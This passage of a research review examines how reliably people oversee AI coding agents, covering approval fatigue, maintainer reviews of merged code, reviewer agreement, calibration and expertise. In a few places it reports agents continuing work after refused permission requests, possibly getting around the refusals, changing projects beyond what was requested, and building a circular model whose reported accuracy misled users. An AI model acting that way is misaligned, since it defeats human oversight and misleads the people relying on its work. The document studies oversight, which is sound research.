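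However, a rejected plan does not prove independent judgement, because people can send plans back for changes quite often and still follow the agent on the choices that matter most. In Anthropic's randomised trial, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical problem with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, they took the agent's favoured option, which had been randomly assigned, 86% of the time.

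### Measuring approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many permission prompts. The fall in the testers' refusals from 17% to 5% is the most direct measurement of it so far, because the commands did not become less dangerous. The classifier's rate stayed steady, which suggests that the late commands were no harder to recognise than the early ones.

The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, though, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, either early or late. Anthropic does not say how the study chose when to swap in the command. If the timing depended on how a session went, people who click yes quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner and made up more of the late group. Some of the fall would then reflect who was answering rather than how tired they were. Anthropic does not give group sizes either. If 100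 testers saw the command late, the 5% would have a confidence interval of about 2% to 11%, still clearly below 17%.

Even if fatigue caused the whole fall in the refusal rate, it explains few of the approvals. If the early rate had held for all 1,053 testers, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, so fatigue during the session would account for about 36 of the 910 approvals. The other testers approved for reasons that were already present near the start and that shorter sessions would not fix, such as habits from earlier work, not understanding the command, or feeling that nothing in the environment mattered.

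In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar decline outside the laboratory, in reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub. They studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such submissions. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest.

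In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, so reviewers did not simply become more lenient. The agents' submissions did not get shorter either, so reviewers were not just seeing smaller changes.

But the agents' code may have improved, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because the companies updated their agents during the period. The researchers take the falling number of comments as a sign of less effort, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most did cut their comments most. Better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers comment mainly when they find something wrong. The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time, but this is hard when every reviewer gains experience as the months go by. The study is good evidence that approvals rose, but weaker evidence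 that fatigue was the cause.

Other work on fatigue relies less on measurement. Turan assumes in a model that each request an approver sees makes the next approval more automatic. Under that assumption, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about a few risky actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from decades of research on automation that supervising a capable system wears down the skills needed to supervise it. That decline would be too slow to see in a single session.

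Checking less is sometimes a deliberate choice. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and saw less value in checking after a run of successes. This can be reasonable. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes 30 seconds, an approver needs more than eight hours to find each dangerous command. That isn't worth the time for a hobby project but may be well worth it for a company's customer database, although the prompts look much the same in both places.

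## Project maintainers judging code that had already been accepted

People who review finished code can take their time, and software projects keep records of which changes they accepted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used such records in a study published on 10 March 2026. It asked open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review a mix of AI-written changes and human-written ones that their projects had merged (accepted into the code) years before. METR did not tell them which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the changes that their projects had already merged.

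### How METR ran the reviews

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent reads a problem's description and writes a fix, and automated tests check whether the fix works. METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the programming tools Sphinx and pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems.

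The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. (METR's counts for each model add up to 265, so the total appears to include 31 failing changes used for a separate check.) METR also had them review the original human fixes for 47 of the 95 problems, chosen at random. The five AI models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the results are now more useful as evidence about reviewers than about AI.

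For each change, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes. They also gave their main reason if they requested changes, estimated how far the change had got towards being acceptable, and rated their own confidence. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. The automated checks that usually run on a new change did not work on old versions of the projects, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also told them not to object if a change didn't include new tests.

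Hiding the author was a sensible precaution. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. The AI code may have been worse, or the reviewers may have been more suspicious of it. Even with the author hidden, METR's maintainers could have guessed who wrote a change from its style, or recognised one that their project had merged.

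### Nearly finished but refused

The maintainers approved 32 of the 47 merged changes (68%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80%). Yet on average they rated the same 47 changes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. They rated around 85% of the changes (40) at 80% or more, so at least eight of the 15 they refused had ratings that high.

A yes-or-no decision can turn small doubts like these into opposite verdicts. Suppose reviewers score each change out of 100 and accept it if the score is at least 88. Their scores scatter around the change's true quality with a standard deviation of five points, which is a fairly small amount of noise. The results depend on how close the change is to the threshold:

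| True quality | Reviewers who accept | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | under 1% | 99% |
| 85 | 27% | 60% |
| 90 | 66% | 55% |
| 98 | 98% | 96% |

The reviewers are equally noisy in every row. They almost always agree on a poor change or an excellent one, but two reviewers of a change with a quality of 90 agree only slightly more than half the time. Reviewers who saw the same quality but set their thresholds a few points apart would produce much the same pattern.

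The acceptance rates in METR's data depend heavily on the threshold for acceptance, even when the maintainers' opinions of the code stay the same. If every change rated at least 80% finished had counted as accepted, the rate for the merged changes would have risen from 68% to 85%. For AI changes that passed the tests, METR's averages imply a rise from about 40% to about 59%.

Some projects try to write down the threshold for rejecting a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition in which maintainers sort possible faults into "blockers", which would stop them merging a change, and faults they would tolerate. In one task, an agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly.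 Users would see the same text, but this is a blocker because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. Another maintainer might reasonably have accepted the change and tidied the code later. Lu and colleagues say that designing such criteria is inherently subjective.

### What the refusals measure

It would be easy to read the 32% refusal rate as noise, but several other things could have contributed to it.

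A project's conventions change over the years, so a maintainer today may dislike code that was normal when the project merged it. In that case, the old and new verdicts could both have been right when they were made.

The lack of automated checks may also have affected the maintainers' decisions. These checks normally settle routine questions, such as whether the formatting is correct or whether the change broke something elsewhere. Without them, a cautious maintainer might have asked for changes when a passing check would have removed the doubt.

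The reviewers also lacked some of the original context. OpenAI points out in a discussion of coding benchmarks that open-source changes often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the problem description, the merged code and the tests do not always match. Someone who knows only the description may object to a decision that the original participants had good reasons for. The original reviewer was also often a different person, as with the animal research protocols, which a second committee re-reviewed.

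Finally, the maintainers lost little by refusing code. In ordinary work, a request for changes usually starts another round, and the author might fix the problem the same afternoon. The 68% is a first-round acceptance rate, like the share of ethics boards that approve a protocol without asking for anything. METR also paid a bonus if other maintainers rated a review as high quality, which may have encouraged reviewers to look for faults.

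Recognising the code probably had the opposite effect. Any maintainer who recognised a merged change had a reason to accept it, so maintainers might have rejected equally good code more often if they had never seen it before.

A second verdict on each change would have helped to distinguish these explanations. But METR divided the scikit-learn changes at random between two maintainers, and the other projects had only one maintainer each, so almost no change received two verdicts and the study gives no kappa. If each maintainer independently had a 68% chance of accepting any merged change, two maintainers would agree on 56% of the changes. If all maintainers would have refused the same 15 changes, they would agree on 100%. METR's data fit either case. The second would point to changed standards rather than noise, because today's maintainers would agree with each other but disagree with whoever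 merged the code.

### Order effects and reasons for refusal

A maintainer could see up to six solutions to the same problem, five by AI models and one by a person, and might have become harsher or more lenient along the way. METR sent out the changes in waves, with no problem appearing twice in a wave, and tested whether acceptance rates differed in later waves after adjusting for the model and the problem. It found no sign of an order effect, as acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave with a standard error of 3.7. But the estimate is not very precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points per wave to a rise of about 9, and changes of that size could add up to a large difference over several waves.

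When the maintainers refused AI-written changes that had passed the tests, their reasons ranged from trivial to serious. Some changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the original problem. A second reviewer can check whether a change breaks something, so two careful people should usually agree about it. Whether a working change is too wordy to merge depends much more on how much wordiness the reviewer will accept.

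As the models improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly rose, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. This may make reviewers less consistent for a while, because nearly all of them reject work that is far below the standard for acceptance, but they disagree about work that is just below it.

### Correcting the acceptance rate

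METR reasoned that if maintainers accept only 68% of code known to be good, they must judge AI code too harshly by the same factor. It therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. In its example, an acceptance rate of 34% becomes a corrected score of 50%.

This treats the 32% as a false refusal rate and allows for no errors of the other kind. To see why, let *t* be the true share of acceptable changes and *f* the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one. The observed acceptance rate is then

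observed = 0.68*t* + *f*(1 − *t*)

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (observed − *f*) / (0.68 − *f*)

METR's division assumes that *f* is zero, meaning that maintainers never accept bad code (a catch rate of 100%). If they accept a tenth of bad changes, the true share in METR's example is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%.

The AI changes that passed the tests had an acceptance rate of about 40%, judging by METR's average scores before and after the correction. The table applies the formula to both figures:

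| Bad changes that maintainers accept | True share if they accept 34% | True share if they accept 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 59% |
| 4% | 47% | 56% |
| 10% | 41% | 52% |
| 20% | 29% | 42% |

METR's separate check gives some evidence about which row is realistic. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and accepted a failing change for only one of the problems, or about 4% (confidence interval 1% to 18%). However, METR did not choose these changes at random, and code that fails its tests is probably easier to reject than bad code that passes them, so *f* is likely to be higher than 4% for the main sample.

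METR's main conclusion, that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests even after allowing for noise, holds up reasonably well. The share of bad changes is 41% by METR's method, 48% if maintainers accept a tenth of bad changes and 58% if they accept a fifth. Correcting for accepted bad changes matters more when comparing agents. If maintainers accept 40% of one agent's changes and 20% of another's, dividing both by 0.68 gives the first agent twice the share of good changes. If maintainers accept a tenth of bad changes, the true shares are 52% and 17%, a threefold difference.

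The 0.68 is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty. Across the confidence interval for the 0.68, the corrected score in METR's example could be from 43% to 63%, even if maintainers never accept bad code.

Maintainers may also treat good AI code differently from good human code. Contributors had often revised the human changes to suit the project before they were merged, whereas the agents had one attempt and no feedback. If maintainers reject more than 32% of adequate but clumsy AI changes, dividing by 0.68 corrects too little. Accepting bad code has the opposite effect, and which effect is larger cannot be determined from METR's data.

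### When several people review the same code

Reviewers sometimes disagree about whether to accept a code change. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) examined 49,694 reviews from two large open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions drew both positive and negative scores. When the positive and negative scores were equally strong, the project still merged the change 71% of the time.

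In one Qt review, the first reviewer gave a change the top score, and another gave it the lowest because its scope was too narrow. They argued for five days without agreeing. A month later the author, who had made several earlier contributions, abandoned the change and never submitted another to that project.

Those reviewers could see each other's scores, and many had chosen what to review, so the figures do not measure independent agreement. In 70% of the divided cases, the positive scores came first. Hirao and colleagues suggest that some reviewers speak up only when a change is about to be merged.

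*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment at Google in which three of the researchers independently judged the same 52 AI-written fixes for five bugs. All the fixes passed the relevant test. Each researcher first wrote their own criteria for a valid fix, and agreement between their verdicts was low, with a kappa of 0.31. They disagreed about what had caused the bug and whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and they sometimes misunderstood the code.

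The researchers then judged the fixes again using a colleague's criteria. Each person's new verdicts matched their own earlier ones with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, so changing the criteria altered the verdicts almost as much as switching to a different person did. When two researchers used the same criteria, kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. Three new reviewers using an improved set of shared criteria reached a kappa of 0.66.

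This is good evidence that much of the disagreement came from the standard each person applied. But with only five bugs, one disputed requirement could change the verdict on many fixes at once. Some disagreement also remained when reviewers shared criteria. In the main study, three reviewers used shared criteria to judge 115 fixes and were unanimous on 70%, which is a pairwise agreement of 80%.

Reviewers also agree fairly well when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) asked 35 professional developers whether each of 189 fixes by older repair programs was equivalent to the fix the project had used. Five developers judged each fix, and all five gave the same answer for 62% of them, with an average kappa of 0.69. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), these developers did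 not maintain the projects, so even their unanimous verdicts could miss unwritten requirements.

Two studies from 2026 also show that agreement depends on the question. For *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, two of the researchers judged whether 30 agent-written fixes that had passed their tests were actually correct. Their kappa was 0.86, meaning they disagreed on about two of the 30. In *MLOps-Bench*, pairs of annotators checked ten fixes that differed from the official solution. Both annotators accepted eight of them, and a third person accepted the other two. These samples are very small, but they suggest that people with time and access to the code can often agree on whether a fix is correct.

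They agree much less on whether the evidence for a change is good enough, or whether a fault matters. In *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026), two raters judged whether 25 pull requests, some by agents and some by people, contained suitable evidence that the changes worked. Their kappa was 0.15. On one of the four questions, one rater's answers tended to follow whether the project had merged the change, which the instructions said to ignore. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Depending on the pair, two experts gave the same label to 48% to 75% of the comments. A reviewer would presumably hold up a change if they thought a comment identified a real bug, but might merge it if they thought the comment was a suggestion.

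Reviewers who compare two changes don't have to decide how good a change must be to be accepted. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026), three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working fixes for the same bugs. They agreed well on which fix was easier to review (a kappa of 0.69) and very well on which stayed closer to the original code (0.85).

Comparing two pieces of work is not always easier than judging one. Evaluators for the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI on freelance projects, agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a piece of work was acceptable, but only 56.9% of the time on which of two pieces was better, with ties allowed. Most of that disagreement was mild, since evaluators preferred opposite pieces in only 5.9% of cases. Agreement on acceptability may have been high because most of the work was clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable, and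 the researchers expect that agreement to fall as AI produces more complex work.

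## Expertise and confidence among people overseeing a coding agent

METR's maintainers knew their projects well and still refused code that those projects had merged. Many people who supervise agents know far less about the work they are judging. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise a coding agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes. The participants fixed 39% of these mistakes and were almost as confident when they missed one as when they fixed one.

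### Correct, broken and quietly wrong code

Each participant completed six short tasks, such as adding up the charges on a member's account. The agent wrote one function per task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They could submit the code once it passed a set of automated checks. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

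In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements.

The paper says that participants readily identified the obvious faults but gives no rate. Participants could hardly have missed these faults, since they could not move on until the checks passed. The paper also gives no false refusal rate (how often participants wrongly objected to correct code), and it reports confidence ratings only for the silent defects.

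Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. That catch rate is almost three times that of Anthropic's testers, but these participants had minutes rather than seconds for each task, and a third of their tasks contained a silent defect. The rate varied greatly between tasks. Nine of 12 people noticed that the billing code ignored refunds, but only one of 12 noticed that a timetable program merged classes when one began just as another ended.

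### Checks that could not have found the defect

Most participants did check the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the compulsory checks, but much of this extra work could not have exposed the defect:

| What the participant did | Tasks | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks | 6 | 0 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | 0 |
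| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 | 0 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 26 |
| Fixed the defect another way, such as by reading the code | 2 | 2 |

In the billing task, a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund should total zero, but the agent's code would give $50. A test without a refund gives the right answer, so repeating it doesn't expose the bug. Some participants asked the agent to "check" its code, but that might not reveal the bug either.

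In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect was missed, the person had never produced evidence that could reveal it. In five cases, the person had such evidence but did not realise what it meant. In the other four, the person recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code after they found the defect, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that reviewing slowly helps people find defects.

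After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks no more often than before, but a larger share of their checks addressed the task's requirements (63%, up from 50%). One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap, so the 51% rate may apply only to people who expect hidden defects.

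An obvious fault had a similar effect, though perhaps a brief one. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this result is tentative.

Professional developers often rely on the same kinds of evidence. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, and identified four shortcuts the developers used when reviewing an agent's work. The developers took the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. All 71 of the silent defects passed the tests, so relying on tests can leave defects undetected.

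One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if their answers were similar. That is reasonable only to the extent that the agents tend to make different mistakes.

### Measuring calibration

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 missed defects, they answered 4 or 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they missed it. In the last three, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

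Calibration is easiest to measure when people state their confidence as a probability of being right. The simplest measure is

overconfidence = mean confidence − share correct

A positive result means that people are too sure of themselves, and a negative one that they are not sure enough. The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

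Suppose Ruth, Peter and a colleague, Anna, each judge 20 prompts and are right about 14 of them:

| Approver | Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% on all 20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Anna | 70% on all 20 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Peter | 90% on ten (nine right) and 50% on ten (five right) | 0 | 0.17 |

Ruth's Brier score is (14 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9²) / 20 = 0.25. Anna's confidence matches her accuracy on average, but it doesn't help identify which of her answers are wrong. All three are equally accurate, but Peter has the best score because his confidence does help identify his wrong answers.

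Applying these measures to the experiment requires assuming how its 1-to-5 confidence ratings correspond to probabilities. If 1 means 0%, 5 means 100% and the steps are equal, average confidence on the silent-defect tasks was 78%. Participants fixed 39% of the defects, so overconfidence was 0.39, ranging from about 0.13 for the billing task to 0.69 for the timetable task.

A different conversion would change these figures but would not make the ratings much more informative. Participants were as confident about the timetable task as about one that recorded attendance (4.08 for both), but fixed the defect three times as often in the attendance task.

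### Why "escalate when unsure" fails

An organisation might tell its approvers to refer a request to someone else whenever they are unsure. If the rule applies below 60% confidence, Peter refers ten prompts, including five of the six he would have got wrong, while Ruth and Anna refer none. If the threshold is raised to 80%, Anna refers every prompt and Ruth still refers none.

A manager who knew that Ruth was overconfident could subtract 20 points from all her confidence ratings. That would correct her average, but her ratings, like Anna's, would still be no lower when she was wrong. Escalation depends on people being less sure when they are wrong, and a fixed adjustment can't create that difference.

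In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, sending every solution with a confidence rating of 3 or lower to a second reviewer would have covered only nine of the 43 missed defects. The other 34 would have gone through because participants were more confident that the code was fine.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. However, the ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because a reviewer who always answered 5 was not necessarily more careful than one who usually answered 3.

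Confidence was just as uninformative in a larger experiment. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition that a program's result should meet and raises an error if it doesn't. The programmers rejected only 49% of the incorrect assertions (their catch rate) and 26% of the correct ones (their false refusal rate). Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

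One incorrect assertion fooled 90% of the programmers who saw it. Two of them picked at random would have agreed 82% of the time, nearly always on the wrong answer, and both would probably have been confident. Their agreement and confidence would not have given a manager any reason to recheck the assertion.

Giving reviewers more explanation can worsen their calibration. Kaufman and Murali found no overall improvement in accuracy when the assertion came with a plain-English comment. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were more confident than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99).

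Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found something similar with a new display for checking an agent's web research. The display listed the task's requirements and put a green tick beside each one the agent had classified as met. Twelve people judged some answers with the new display and some with an ordinary log. They were right 77% of the time with the display and 73% with the log, a difference of two answers out of 48. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the display, compared with 3.6 with the log. Requirements that the agent had wrongly classified as met also got green ticks, which may have made people more confident in wrong answers.

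### How much experience helps

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who described themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the individual rates are rough, but the overall trend was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so regular use of an agent may not teach people to supervise it.

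Kaufman and Murali, by contrast, found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill or practice at writing assertions predicted accuracy. Their programmers had to follow a dense logical statement. General experience may help less with that than with thinking of a case where a billing program might fail, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether this explains the different results.

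Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, chose participants with different levels of expertise. Twenty professionals at a technology company, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, had 30 minutes to work with an agent to build a model that would predict which employees were likely to leave. The data did not record who had left, so the model needed a substitute for that outcome. If no one intervened, the agent invented one from certain variables and then "predicted" it from the same variables. The resulting model appeared to be more than 90% accurate, but that figure did not measure how well it predicted real departures.

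Fifteen people produced a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people noticed it. They were four of the six experts (67%) and seven of the nine novices (78%). If one more expert had made the mistake, the experts' rate would have been higher than the novices', so these figures can't show that expertise helped people avoid the flaw.

Expertise made a larger difference to how well people understood their own models. Experts averaged 51% on questions about those models, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the job to several agents and run out of time before reviewing the result. Delegating to an agent makes it easy for approvers not to apply their expertise.

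People who trusted AI more before the session were also more confident in the result, but their work was no better. Their confidence may therefore reflect their attitude to AI more than the quality of the work.

### What an approver may not know

Expertise mismatch is the gap between what a decision requires the approver to know and what they actually know. For example, an approver asked to allow `git clean -fdx` might not understand the command, the system it affects or what the user wanted.

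An approver who doesn't understand the command may not realise that the `x` extends the deletion to ignored files. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had accepted an agent's work despite similar gaps in their knowledge. One usually trusted the agent when it used a library the developer had never worked with. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

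This gap is probably the easiest to close because the missing information is the same for everyone. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), pressing Ctrl+E at some permission prompts shows an explanation of the command and its risks without running it. Kaufman and Murali's results are a reason not to expect too much from such explanations.

Someone can know exactly what the command does without knowing the system it runs on. Deleting ignored files is harmless in a folder of temporary files but not in one that holds the only copy of a password. The handbook advises users to ask which files, account or machine a command will touch and whether they can undo it. Users can't learn this from a general explanation of `git clean`. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study were especially careful with old, interconnected code, where a change could affect other parts of the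 product, while some let agents work almost freely on prototypes.

An approver may also understand both the command and the system without knowing what the user intended. For example, the programmer may have wanted to delete the ignored files to get a completely fresh copy of the project. This is a bigger problem when a company sends requests to a separate reviewer than when the user is also the approver.

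Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied an agent that had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Any member of the family would know whether this was right, but a specialist could read every step of the agent's work and still not know. Users also don't always know what they want, and some in the study changed their idea of a good answer while the agent was working.

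These gaps need different remedies, and fixing one can create another. A security specialist is likely to understand `git clean -fdx` better than the programmer who received the prompt, but is less likely to know what is in the folder or why the programmer wanted the tests fixed. Escalation helps only if the new reviewer knows what the first one didn't, and the first reviewer may not be able to tell what knowledge they lack.

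The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had written requirements and worked on very small programs, so they had little to learn about the user's intentions or the wider system. They still missed 61% of the silent defects. People who supervise agents in a large company may lack all three kinds of knowledge.

### What practitioners can see of an agent's actions

An approver can also lack information because the agent's tools don't show it. Salerno and colleagues found that 73% of the 115 practitioners they surveyed believed they fully understood what their agents did. Yet 63% sometimes doubted that an agent was taking the actions it claimed, so at least 41 people must have given both answers. They may have meant that they understood how agents work in general but weren't sure about particular actions. The 18 people interviewed were more modest, and almost half described their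 understanding as partial or absent.

Practitioners learn what an agent has done mainly from its changes and the records it leaves. Seventy-four per cent of respondents reviewed its changes by hand, and 67% looked at its logs or stated reasoning. Interviewees knew less about how the agent made decisions, where it sent their data or what its subagents (helper agents it starts) were doing. More information would not necessarily solve this, since 42% of respondents sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or had too much to read.

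Forty-eight per cent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. These figures are self-reported, so the true share who read carefully may be lower.

The outcome of a decision can be just as unclear. One interviewee approved an action and then saw the agent do something else. The same person once refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee had not requested.

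### Whether experts agree more than novices

Greater knowledge should bring approvers closer together when it leads nearly all of them to the right answer. When the problem is hard, it can have the opposite effect. The catch rates for silent defects give a rough idea of how often two people with the same level of skill would get the same result on the same defect:

| Python skill | Defects fixed | Expected agreement |
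|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 17% | 72% |
| Intermediate | 39% | 52% |
| Advanced | 57% | 51% |

The calculation assumes that everyone at a given level has the same chance of fixing every defect. Some defects were easier than others, so actual agreement would be higher at each level. The beginners would probably still agree most, because nearly all of them miss the defect. The advanced programmers would need to catch 83% of defects to agree as often as the beginners do.

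No published experiment appears to have given experts and novices the same permission prompts and compared how often each group agreed. In ethics review, the WHEAT study included too few boards with paediatric expertise to show whether expertise affects agreement. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) had experts and non-experts rate analyses by AI agents and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near zero mean that raters do not consistently tell good work from bad. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.15 among the experts and 0.11 among the non-experts. The sample was very small and the two groups rated the work under different arrangements, so this is hardly evidence that novices agree more, but it does not support the view that experts do.

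Experts can agree well when they apply a written rule. In *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), three specialists in agent safety judged 24 requests for phone permissions. In one, a clock app requested microphone access while an agent was setting an alarm. The rule was to allow only what the task needed, and the specialists' verdicts had a kappa of 0.87. When the same specialists graded how necessary each permission was, kappa fell to 0.57.

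For *ScopeJudge* (2026), five professional penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, judged whether 4,897 actions proposed by an agent were within the limits the client had set. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.64. Only 7.7% of the actions were violations. If each tester flagged about that share, two testers agreed on roughly 95% of all actions, but when one flagged an action, another also flagged it only about two-thirds of the time.

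Without a shared rule, practitioners seem to set different limits on what an agent may do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% of those who answered the questions on permissions would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 56% would never give it full administrator rights, and 23% would never let it delete anything. Two respondents picked at random would agree about 53% of the time on sensitive data, 51% on administrator rights and 64% on deletion. Some may have good reasons to differ, since they work on different systems.

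Experts therefore agreed most in studies that also gave them a rule, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from their expertise and how much from the rule. Novices with the same rule might have agreed almost as often. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give experts and novices the same requests, both with and without the rule, and include enough dangerous requests to see whether the experts agreed because they recognised the danger.

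## How far ethics boards predict the reliability of agent approvers

No study has given the same item to both ethics boards and people who approve the actions of AI agents. Predicting one group's reliability from the other's therefore means relying on separate experiments, which differ in who the judges were, how long they took and whether anyone knew the right answer. The table compares six of these experiments, including the reviews of already merged code that METR (2026) collected.

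| Study | Judges and items | Time per decision | Pairwise agreement | Right answer known? | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gale and colleagues | 12 UK ethics boards, one trial protocol | Median of 14 working days after the meeting | 59% | No | Unknown |
| Goldman and Katz | 22 US ethics boards, three flawed protocols | – | Fairly high on verdicts, low on reasons | Yes | – |
| Yan | 34 users, 18 actions | 8 seconds | 59% on overreach, about 77% on all actions | Yes, by the task standard | 81% |
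| Anthropic | 1,053 testers, one dangerous command each | – | 77% | Yes | 14% |
| METR | 4 maintainers, 47 merged changes | – | Not measured | Assumed, because the projects had merged them | 68% |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 people, two silent defects each | About 8 minutes for the whole task | 59% and 83% on two of the tasks | Yes | 39% |

The agreement figures in the last row are for the billing program, which nine of 12 people fixed, and the timetable program, which one of 12 fixed. Agreement was higher on the timetable program.

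In the table, measured agreement ranges from 59% to 83%, and the share of correct verdicts ranges from 14% to 81%. The two don't rise together, so anyone forecasting how approvers will perform has to estimate each separately.

### The argument from boards to approvers

The case for predicting approvers from boards has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ethics boards often disagree about identical protocols.
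2. Boards work under better conditions than approvers, because they deliberate as a group, ask questions and take days or weeks.
3. Reviewers who work under worse conditions agree less often and make more mistakes.
4. Approvers therefore disagree at least as often as boards do, and are wrong at least as often.

The premise about working conditions is mostly true, although an approver who is also the user knows what the user wanted, and no board has comparable knowledge about a study. The other two premises need more examination.

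### Committees and ordinary cases

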